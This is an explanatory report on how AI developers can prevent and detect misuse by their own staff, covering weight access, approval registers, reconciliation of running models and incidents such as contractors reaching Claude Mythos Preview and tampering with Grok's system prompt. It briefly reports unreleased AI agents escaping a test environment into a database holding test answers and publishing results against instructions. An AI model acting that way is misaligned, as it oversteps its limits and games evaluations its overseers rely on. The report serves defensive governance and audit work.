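# Internal audit for detecting misuse of AI systems by a developer's own staff

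## What staff can misuse, and who is meant to notice

Internal audit tests a company's controls and reports on them to the board of directors, independently of management. At an AI developer, some of those controls are meant to prevent or detect misuse by staff, such as an engineer releasing a model without approval or a researcher taking a copy of one to a new employer. Engineers restrict access, security teams monitor it, compliance staff check conduct against the law and company rules, and internal auditors test whether the others did their work.

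Few cases of such misuse are public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Other cases remain allegations. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats a Chinese news report, picked up by Reuters, that an intern sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

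### What a developer has to protect

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a thief could strip out its safeguards. Weights are therefore the most obvious thing to guard, but staff can do a lot of harm without copying them.

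Developers run their newest models in-house before anyone else can use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, and at that point had no plan to release it generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. During those weeks, an employee with access had a tool that almost nobody outside the company could get.

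Some internal versions also lack the safety training and filters of the public product. Researchers call them "helpful-only" models and need them for testing, since refusals hide how much help a model could have given. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial on virology protocols. But without refusals, a rogue employee faces one less barrier. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use these versions.

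A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before a user's words. Stix and colleagues count prompts as part of the AI system, along with the weights and any databases from which the model retrieves information, because they strongly influence what the system can do. Someone who rewrites a system prompt therefore changes the deployed product without changing the model.

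The other things staff can misuse are code, research secrets and computing power. The convicted Google engineer took custom hardware designs and software for advanced training, which would help a competitor build its own model. Computing power matters because the chips are expensive, and because an insider who can use the company's machines doesn't need to steal the weights.

### Insiders, and four kinds of misuse

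In this report, an insider is an employee, contractor or vendor's worker to whom a company has given access to its premises, systems or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a slightly wider definition that covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge, including a former employee whose password still works.

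Delaney and colleagues describe insiders who misuse, exfiltrate (smuggle out) or maliciously modify internal models. A slightly different division, into four kinds of act, helps people building controls because each kind leaves traces in a different record. The examples that follow are invented.

Unsanctioned deployment or change means running, releasing or altering a model without the approval the company's rules require. For example, an engineer who is tired of waiting for a safety review might put a new model version on an internal server for forty colleagues. The engineer means no harm and probably thinks of it as a favour. The evidence would be a running model with no matching approval.

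Staff can transfer model weights or secrets out of the company's control. For example, a researcher who has accepted a job with a competitor might upload weight files to a private storage account, or email notes to a personal account about a training method that took the team a year to find. Records of data leaving the network would show the transfer, if the company keeps them.

Staff can use more access than their job requires without copying anything. For example, a contractor hired to grade test answers might find that their account also opens another team's folder on an unreleased model, and read it every week out of curiosity. Because the system allows each visit, someone would notice the problem only by comparing the contractor's permissions with their actual work.

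Use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose is the hardest of the four kinds of misuse to detect. For example, a security analyst approved to test software with a helpful-only model might ask it for a way into a former partner's email account. If the analyst did this during normal working hours, a log that records only who opened which model would show nothing unusual. The misuse would appear only in what the analyst typed. The most severe examples Delaney and colleagues place in this category are the development of biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

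One person can do several of these things in a row, and the researcher with the private storage account may well have started by browsing folders.

### Mistakes, outsiders and AI agents

CISA separates intentional threats from unintentional ones, and divides the unintentional ones into accidents and negligence. Mistyping an address and sending a confidential file to a competitor is an accident, while knowing a policy and ignoring it is negligence. An engineer who deliberately breaks a known rule but means no harm is hard to place in this scheme. It makes more sense to count that as misuse, because misuse differs from an honest mistake in that the person knew the act was off limits, whether or not they meant damage. Logs seldom show what the person knew. A file sent to the wrong address looks the same in the log whether it was sent by mistake or on purpose, so an alert can only start an inquiry.

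An outside attacker has to get past the company's defences, while an insider, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out, starts with valid credentials and knows the systems. CISA uses the term "collusive threats" for insiders who work with someone outside. For example, an intelligence service could recruit an engineer instead of breaking in.

The newest complication is the AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with access to tools and files. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts two such incidents that OpenAI has admitted. In one, models without guardrails, including an unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment and into a database at the company Hugging Face that held the answers to the test. In the other,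 an unreleased model posted its benchmark results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite instructions to keep them private.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that a misaligned AI agent should count as an insider, at least in government agencies and other high-stakes settings. On their account, an insider threat requires authorised access and a damaging action, and an agent can meet both conditions. Most official definitions, however, refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may miss agents altogether. Delaney and colleagues instead ask developers for separate safety arguments about rogue staff and about misbehaving models.

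Pistillo and colleagues have a good case on containment, since tight permissions and a complete log help against both staff misuse and agents that act without instruction. Finding out what happened is a different job, because investigators can interview an employee and a court can convict one. When an agent works under an employee's account, a log line with the employee's name may record a command that no human gave, or a deliberate theft that the employee now blames on the agent. Controls on staff need some way to tell these apart, so this report treats agents that act without instruction as a separate category, while an agent that carries out an employee's forbidden order counts as the employee's tool.

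### Three lines and one access log

Companies commonly divide risk work according to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the management and staff who carry out the business and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit. The IIA published a revised version of the model in its *Statements of Position* on 8 July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

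An access log can illustrate the division of responsibility. Suppose an engineering team runs the store that holds a developer's model weights. As the first line, the team allows thirty accounts to open the files and sets the system to log every attempt, recording the account, the time, the file, and whether access was granted.

Security and compliance staff form the second line. Security staff search the log for unusual behaviour, such as an account that suddenly reads fifty times its usual amount of data. Compliance staff check the same log against the company's policies, its legal duties and the approval register, which lists which models may run, where, for whom, for what purpose and until when.

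Months later, internal audit tests all the log entries from a six-month period. The auditors check whether anyone outside the thirty authorized people got in, whether security staff investigated their alerts or just closed them, and whether an engineer could have switched the log off for an hour. They report the answers to the board, usually to its audit committee, so a head of security whose team closed alerts unread cannot suppress the finding.

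In real companies, the lines can overlap. Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that information security belongs at least partly to the first line, because security staff design and operate controls as well as advising on them. At an AI developer, the same security team may well build the permission system and then monitor its use, which would mean checking its own work. The IIA's earlier text, from 2020, allowed for such overlap by defining the lines as roles and letting one person hold two of them. It also described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management". Where the first and second lines overlap, internal audit is the only party inside the company that can judge the monitoring without having taken part in it.

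Many developers may not have an internal audit function. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found that leading developers did not seem to have one, though he noted that they might have set one up privately or under another name. A later version of the paper draws on public information up to 2024. European rules do not clearly require an internal audit function either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for risk among five levels, from the board down to outside auditors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists internal auditors among them with the qualification "if available".

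### Internal audit does not watch the staff

Checking logs every day for signs of theft is mostly second-line work rather than internal audit's job. If someone copies the model weights, security staff should notice, but the auditors may have no reason to open that log for months.

Internal audit is deliberately kept separate from management. Under the IIA's 2020 text, auditors stay out of management decisions and decline to give assurance on any activity for which they are or recently were responsible. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* states more bluntly that a function cannot be independent of management and also carry management's responsibilities. Auditors who monitored the access log every day could not give the board an independent view of whether the monitoring worked.

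Some of the confusion comes from the term "internal audit". Schuett distinguishes the strict sense, a standing function with a reporting line to the board, from a looser sense that covers any check by a company's own people, including one team's test of another team's model. Even in the strict sense, the boundary is not always clear, since heads of audit sometimes take on second-line duties, and the IIA then requires safeguards for their independence. Software is blurring the boundary further. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, describes AI tools that continuously track the coverage of controls and send an alert when they find a risk that nobody monitors. Even those tools track controls rather than employees. Auditors can happen upon a theft while testing a log, but more often they will find that the company would have missed one.

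### Controls on paper and in practice

The IIA defines a control broadly, as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. For misuse by staff, it is useful to distinguish preventive controls, which stop an act, from detective controls, which reveal it. Blocking a contractor's access to a folder is preventive, as is requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. Reviewing the access log is detective. A program that monitors outgoing data can be either, depending on whether the company sets it to block transfers or only raise alerts.

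Preventing the theft of model weights is usually better than detecting it, because an alert five minutes after the upload does not bring the file back. Prevention does much less against misuse by an analyst who needs access to a helpful-only model to do the job. Unless the company removes that access, it has to rely largely on detection.

Either sort of control can fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose a rule requires the head of each team to confirm every quarter that everyone on the weight-access list still needs to be there. If team heads can confirm their own names, the design is faulty, and following the rule perfectly will not fix it. Even if the design is sound, an auditor who asks for the year's four reviews might find that two were in good order, one never took place, and in one a manager approved 212 names in ninety seconds. That is a failure of operating effectiveness,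 meaning whether a control worked in practice over a period, and the auditor could not have found it by reading the policy.

Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents. They argue that a breach should reduce trust in paper assurances if the security measures had looked adequate on paper. They consider arguments based on access controls and monitoring strongest when the developer regularly has someone try to get past those measures.

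Transformer reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require third-party audits of whether AI developers follow their own safety plans, but not of whether the plans are any good. A developer could pass with a plan that never aimed to stop the most dangerous insiders. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated insiders" were still outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, because defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

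## Limiting who can reach models and weights

Controls on insiders usually start with access, because employees can't copy files they can't open. Tight access also makes theft and snooping easier to spot. Suppose 3,000 people at a developer can read a folder of training research, and together they open it 1,500 times a week. If a thief opens it once and the security team has time to check twenty visits, the team has a one in 75 chance of checking the thief's. If the developer cuts the list to fifteen people who together open the folder twenty times a week, the team can check every visit. The system refuses everyone else and logs each refusal, so someone can ask about it.

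The extreme case is a file that nobody has any reason to open, such as a set of fake model weights. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe planting such weights and watching for anyone who touches them. The plans were non-binding, though Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place.

### Listing and ranking what there is to reach

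A developer first needs to list every copy of the weights, including versions saved during training, backups, and copies on a cloud provider's machines, because it can't restrict access to a copy it has forgotten about. The list should also include every way someone can use an unreleased model without access to its weights, such as internal chat tools, vendors' platforms, agents that run under an employee's account, and API keys, which are passwords that let a program send requests to a model.

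*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI developers, describes the kinds of internal model that belong on the list. These include helpful-only versions, models built for in-house jobs such as monitoring other models, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. They also include models given extra training on, say, biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become. Some of these may never go through a capability evaluation, because nobody intends to release them.

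Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the company's models. According to the essay, the list appears to group derivatives under the parent model's name, so a modified in-house copy of Claude Opus 4.6 would share an entry with the public version. That may be enough detail for the public, but anyone deciding who can access each copy needs a list that gives each copy its own entry.

The next step is to rank the entries by possible harm. The essay suggests an automated first pass based on what each model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and how it differs from the model it came from. The strictest controls would then apply to internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released.

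The list creates the most work for researchers who make many small variants of a model, because every variant needs an entry. In return, ranking the models means these researchers don't always have to work under the strictest rules. Security staff can check the company's machines against the list and seek an explanation for any weights that aren't on it.

### Granting less access

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current job requires. Often, that job requires no access to model weights. For example, a researcher studying how a model answers chemistry questions needs to send prompts and read the replies, and an internal service can handle both without giving access to the weight files. Anthropic's 2024 plans describe such research tools, along with separate permissions for each role. The plans also include similar limits on access to training techniques and hyperparameters,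 the settings that control a training run.

Access limits make researchers wait. Someone who notices a strange result in the evening may have to request and justify access before finding out whether the result is worth pursuing. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model, are likely to be affected most because they often need the weights themselves. If the wait is too long, people start borrowing each other's accounts, and the log records the wrong name.

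Developers can also separate projects, so that staff on one can't read another's code, data or plans unless they have a reason to. This limits how much one disloyal employee can take. It also makes browsing visible, because if someone tries to open four other teams' folders in an afternoon, the access log will show four refusals.

Limiting access to models and weights makes it harder for staff to share their work. AI research grew out of universities, where people talk about unfinished work, and developers have kept some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. If staff can't see what other projects are doing, two teams may spend a month solving the same problem, or a safety researcher may never see the change in training that explains a worrying test result.

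### OpenAI's shared code repository

In a November 2026 Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, five unnamed people familiar with the matter said that some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", and that anyone with access to the code could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

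OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters's sources confirmed. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states.

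The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI's reply addresses the fear that an employee could steal the weights fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about research secrets, because it covers only "much of" the most sensitive work, and technical details can be valuable to a competitor even without the weights.

Wide internal access also helps outsiders who break in. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, but those channels could still have held information worth stealing. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

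The monorepo's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly, and staff also have AI search tools. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer at the time, used such a tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged him in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the case is unproved. A search tool should return only files that the person searching is allowed to open. Even then, it will turn up files that people could always read but would never have found by hand, so old and careless permissions matter more than they used to.

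Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI has since given up at least some velocity, if a Reuters source is right that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces a 3 November post in which the company announced rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional bug reports and another security "sprint" with researchers from an outside firm. Outside researchers can find flaws in a repository's access controls, but OpenAI still has to decide which of its own employees need access.

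### Second approvals and expiry dates

Some jobs require dangerous access. For example, an engineer may have to move a full set of weights to a new data centre. Under two-person approval, the engineer files a request with a reason, and the system opens the files only after a second authorised person has checked and approved the request.

Anthropic's 2024 plans for access to weights require a written justification, another employee's approval, and confirmation on a physical security device. They also require code review for production code. Without that review, an engineer could bypass the approval by changing the software that enforces it. An administrator who can grant access alone could also bypass it, so the approval rule has to cover administrators' own rights.

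If staff must give a reason and get a colleague's approval before they can access model weights, a lone thief has to deceive or recruit that colleague. Investigators can also compare the stated reason with what the person did. If an engineer cited a slow server in the request but the log shows that they copied every weight file, investigators can start by asking about that discrepancy.

Waiting for a second person's approval takes time, especially when a system fails at night and everyone else is asleep. Companies usually need an emergency route for such cases, and security staff should look into every use of it. Someone who has to approve forty requests a day will soon stop reading them, so it is better to require a second approval only for the few actions at the top of the harm ranking.

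Access should also end on a set date. Anthropic's plans call for temporary access to weights, with only the permissions the job requires. A two-week permission lapses unless somebody renews it, so nobody has to remember to remove it. Any later attempt to use the expired permission also stands out in the log. Researchers will sometimes lose a weekend's work because a permission expired on Friday night, but a warning a few days earlier prevents most of these losses.

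### Reviews, job changes and departures

Expiry dates don't suit access that staff need for as long as they hold a job, so the company has to check from time to time whether they still need it. A manager who sees only a list of names will tend to approve them all. An access review works better if the list also shows when each person last used the permission. If a researcher hasn't opened a folder for six months, the manager can remove the access and see whether anyone complains. Occasionally someone will, because the folder was for a task done once a year.

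Reviews can also find a permission that nobody remembers granting. It may be left over from an old project, or an insider may have arranged it. Security staff can then investigate a permission that the daily log would not have flagged, because the system treats every use of it as normal.

People who change teams often keep access they no longer need. The new team gives them the permissions they need on the first day, but removing the old ones is less urgent. After three moves, a researcher may be able to open the files of four teams. The simplest fix is to remove the old access when the move takes effect, with a short extension if the person has to hand over work.

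When somebody leaves, the company should close their account and cancel their API keys as soon as the job ends. It should also change any passwords the person shared with colleagues, since closing the account doesn't affect those. This inconveniences researchers little, apart from having to replace a key that some forgotten program still depends on. Detection also gets much easier, because a login attempt on a former employee's account has few innocent explanations, unlike a current employee's login at midnight.

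Contractors are harder to keep track of because they work for another company. A vendor may move a worker to another client and not tell the developer until weeks later. Contracts can require same-day notice, and the developer can set each account to expire with the assignment, which limits how long a worker keeps access if notice is late.

### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to 40 large technology companies, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had also been using the model. According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information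 about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence at that point that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its core systems.

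Anthropic probably reported the outcome four months later in its August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few people who labelled data for its vendors had used a flaw to get an API key and then run models outside their assignments. One of these was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Nobody took model weights or customer data. This is very probably the incident Bloomberg reported, though the article doesn't connect the two. The model and the month match, and two weeks is the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. If so, Anthropic has admitted the contractors' misuse, but the forum group's involvement rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

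Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and the warning came from outside, so the company's own monitoring had missed it. Least privilege could have made the key much less useful. If a labelling contractor's key works only for the models assigned to that contractor, guessing another model's location doesn't give the contractor access to it.

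The same report disclosed a much larger lapse on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run there because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even less sophisticated would-be attackers, and thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

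Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which contractors attacked the model to test it. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, although it depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. But Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about had become more likely.

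This happened partly because Anthropic had not listed every route for misuse. Its February risk report, which included the published list of models, left out the feedback platforms. The company has since tightened some other routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes asking every outside organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

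### What developers promise about insiders

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights that gave the industry a common scale of security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes the upper levels. A system at SL3 can likely stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". One at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the institutions most capable in cyberattacks, and one at SL5, the highest level, can likely stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

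The essay puts leading developers at roughly SL3 in 2026, with a few SL4 measures, such as letting only approved software run on company machines. That estimate looks generous for insiders, because contractors reached Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard (not to be confused with SL3) leaves out sophisticated insiders. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that current industry measures are probably too weak to protect internal models from sophisticated attackers, and that developers should learn from nuclear and biological research.

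METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, found commitments to protect model weights in eleven of twelve published policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR describes these commitments as measures against access by "unauthorized actors", a term that fits an outsider with a stolen password better than an employee who misuses authorized access.

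The policies mostly set requirements according to what a model can do. OpenAI requires security controls during development for models at its "High" capability threshold, and further safeguards for those at "Critical", whether or not it plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but finds the details vague or missing, and points out that an internal model nobody evaluates may never trigger the rule. Google DeepMind likewise defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk without extra protection. Meta promises to stop development if it can't mitigate a critical risk. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This condition tests only refusals, so it offers little assurance against misuse by an employee who has a copy that doesn't refuse.

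Thresholds like these determine when protection has to increase. An auditor would still need to know which employees may access the model and which kinds of insider the protection is supposed to stop.

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insider threats its ASL-3 security standard does not cover. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, meaning very capable staff under the control of a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic put the standard into effect that same month, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Because the company employs many skilled engineers, the wider exclusion could cover many of the people with the most access.

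People disagree about whether employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models count as insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that calling them insiders would be "a big stretch". On that reading, Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from them as from other outsiders. If they do count as insiders, the promise excludes the sophisticated ones and is much weaker.

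The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Once AI can replace a developer's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

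Anthropic's plans for what it will do regardless of competitors are more modest. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both human insiders and AI systems. It also aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July of that year. The company describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

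Anthropic has also tried to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose under stricter security. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to build a small copy of its main research systems under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026, the company delayed the project to concentrate on ordinary hardening, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure the lost productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The October update gives no figure for the loss.

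*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends consulting staff widely about what they want from a more secure workplace before changing the rules. This matters because a researcher who finds the rules unbearable can leave for a competitor with looser ones, and will remember much of what they worked on.

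## Finding deployments and changes that nobody approved

Engineers who deploy models need access to them, so restricting access won't stop those engineers from deploying a model that nobody approved. To catch an unapproved deployment, the company has to compare the models it is running with the models it has approved, which requires good records of both.

### What an approval should contain

The approval register should have an entry for every deployment. A useful entry lists the exact version of the model, its purpose, who may use it, which safeguards must be on, and when the approval ends. It also names the owner responsible for the deployment and the person who approved it.

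For example, an entry might allow twelve people on a cyber testing team to use a helpful-only model to look for flaws in the company's own software until 30 June, with every request logged. Anyone can check each of these conditions. If a thirteenth person uses the model, the model is still running on 1 July, or logging is off, the deployment is no longer approved.

A fingerprint identifies a model version more reliably than a name, because an engineer can swap the files and keep the old name. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the whole file, so changing even one weight changes the code. The same method works for a system prompt.

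The purpose is harder to pin down, because an entry that gives it as "research" permits nearly anything. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a more useful approach that sorts uses of AI into groups. "Restricted" uses come with specific limits. "Sensitive" uses, such as those affecting physical safety or human rights, require notice to the company's Office of Responsible AI. "Unsupported" uses are foreseeable ones for which nobody designed or evaluated the system. A register of internal models could similarly list a few forbidden uses next to the permitted one.

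If a company's rule is that no model may answer requests from outside the team that built it without a current entry in a register, an auditor only has to look for the entry. Suppose instead that the company has no register and only requires "appropriate review" before any "significant" deployment. An engineer who shares a new model with forty colleagues can say that forty people isn't significant and that a chat with the team lead was appropriate. The auditor may disagree but has nothing to test the claim against.

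If every experimental variant needed its own entry, researchers would soon paste the same text into every form. A standing approval could instead let a team run any variant within set limits, such as a maximum of seven days, one group of machines, and no users outside the team. The limits have to be tight, because people who want to avoid review will call their deployment an experiment.

The register should also list exemptions and who granted them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip a safety board's review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If exemptions had been valid only once the legal team entered them in a register, she could have checked his claim there.

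### Listing what is running

Security staff need records that a team doesn't write itself, because a team that skipped approval for a model may also leave it out when asked which models it runs. Three kinds of records are useful.

Computing records from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the company's chips, show which account started a job, when, on which machines, and often which files it loaded. Network records show which machines receive requests and send replies. Billing records from cloud providers show which machines the company is paying for, including any on an account that someone opened outside the normal process.

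Each record has gaps that another can fill. If an engineer labels a job "data cleaning" and uses it to run a chatbot, the scheduler will list it as data cleaning, but the network records will show forty colleagues sending it requests all day. If a team rents its own cloud machines, the scheduler and the company's network may show nothing, but the charge will appear on the monthly invoice. Security staff should get daily spending figures if the provider offers them, so that they can find the charge sooner.

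The result is a list of endpoints, the addresses at which running models accept requests. The list won't be complete, because a small model can run on a laptop and a partner company can run a model on its own machines, where the developer may see nothing.

Auditors who only check which models are running each Monday will miss a model that ran from Tuesday to Thursday. It is better to use the logs to reconstruct everything that has run since the last check. The deploying team must not be able to edit those logs.

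### Reconciling the list with the register

Reconciliation means comparing the two records and explaining every mismatch. A program can do the comparison by matching fingerprints. It should look for running models with no approval, which are the obvious worry, and also for approvals with no running model. The latter are usually harmless, but someone should close them, because another team could later use one to make an unapproved deployment look approved.

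A person then has to explain each mismatch, and should come from outside the deploying team, because a team that skipped a review has an incentive to call the mismatch a clerical error. For example, if the team says that only two testers used the model, a reviewer from security can check the request log, find 31 accounts, and ask about the other 29.

In an invented example, a developer finds 400 running endpoints, of which 385 match a current approval. Of the other 15, nine have expired approvals, four are tests that nobody registered, and two have no known owner. The deadlines below are also invented, but they suggest a rough order in which to act.

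Security staff start with the two endpoints that have no known owner. Within an hour, they disconnect both from the network but leave the machines on, because switching them off could destroy evidence. They then look up which account started each job and who pays for it. One may belong to someone who left in the spring and forgot about it. If staff still can't explain an endpoint after a day, they treat it as a suspected breach and search older logs for other jobs from the same account.

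The four unregistered tests have owners, so a reviewer asks them the same day which model each test uses, who has access, and whether the safeguards are on. If a test runs a helpful-only model or has users outside the team, it stops until somebody approves it. Owners of the other tests get two working days to register them or shut them down. The company should record all four as breaches even if it approves them later. Otherwise, teams will learn that they can deploy first and ask for approval afterwards.

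The nine expired approvals are probably late paperwork, so their owners get two working days to renew them or switch the models off. The exception is a model that was allowed to run without a safeguard for a limited time. That permission has lapsed, so the safeguard should be restored the same day. The reviewer should also check who owns the nine approvals, because if one team owns seven of them, it has probably stopped taking expiry dates seriously.

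Fifteen mismatches are manageable, but it seems quite possible that a company's first comparison will turn up 150. In that case, staff should start with those involving the most dangerous models and tidy up the rest later.

### Comparing prompts, settings and safeguards

The 385 matches still need checking, because a match shows only that the right model is running. Its prompt may have changed, or someone may have turned off a filter. Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, had a legitimate purpose but ran without their biological-weapons filters. A routine comparison of live settings with approved ones could have found the problem in the first week, if the platforms were in the register and their entry required the filters.

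A program can check prompts by capturing the text the model receives and comparing it with the approved text. Checking only the file in the code repository isn't enough, because software may add instructions before the prompt reaches the model. Some additions, such as the date or the user's name, are normal, so the program has to allow those parts to vary.

Testing a safeguard filter is safer than reading its setting, because the setting can be on while the filter is broken. Staff can send a few requests that the filter should block and check whether it does.

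These comparisons work only if somebody reviewed the approved version properly. In a change review, the author proposes a new prompt or setting, a second person reads what differs from the old one, and the review tool records both names. The system that runs the model should accept only versions reviewed this way. If engineers can also edit the live prompt directly, nothing enforces the review, and someone in a hurry will skip it.

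### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok 3, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI didn't hide the prompt. The Decoder (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Reviewers had reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live.

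If so, comparing the live prompt with the approved one would have found nothing, because the instruction was in both. Babuschkin's explanation also doesn't account for why the reviewers, who presumably had absorbed the culture, approved the prompt. One sentence is easy to overlook in a large update, so a company could require separate review of any line that mentions a named person. It could also ask the model a fixed set of political questions before and after each change and read the answers that differ.

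The change in May was far more visible because on 14 May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about something else. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone had "circumvented" its code review process for prompts.

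Users on X noticed first, as they had in February. Grok appeared to be back to normal the next day, and on the evening of 15 May xAI announced that it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The change was therefore live for less than two days, probably less than one.

This time, a program that compared the live prompt with the approved text every few minutes would have had a good chance of catching the change, and it could have raised an alert before most people in California were awake. That would have worked only if someone was on duty to read the alert and the person who made the change could not also edit the approved copy.

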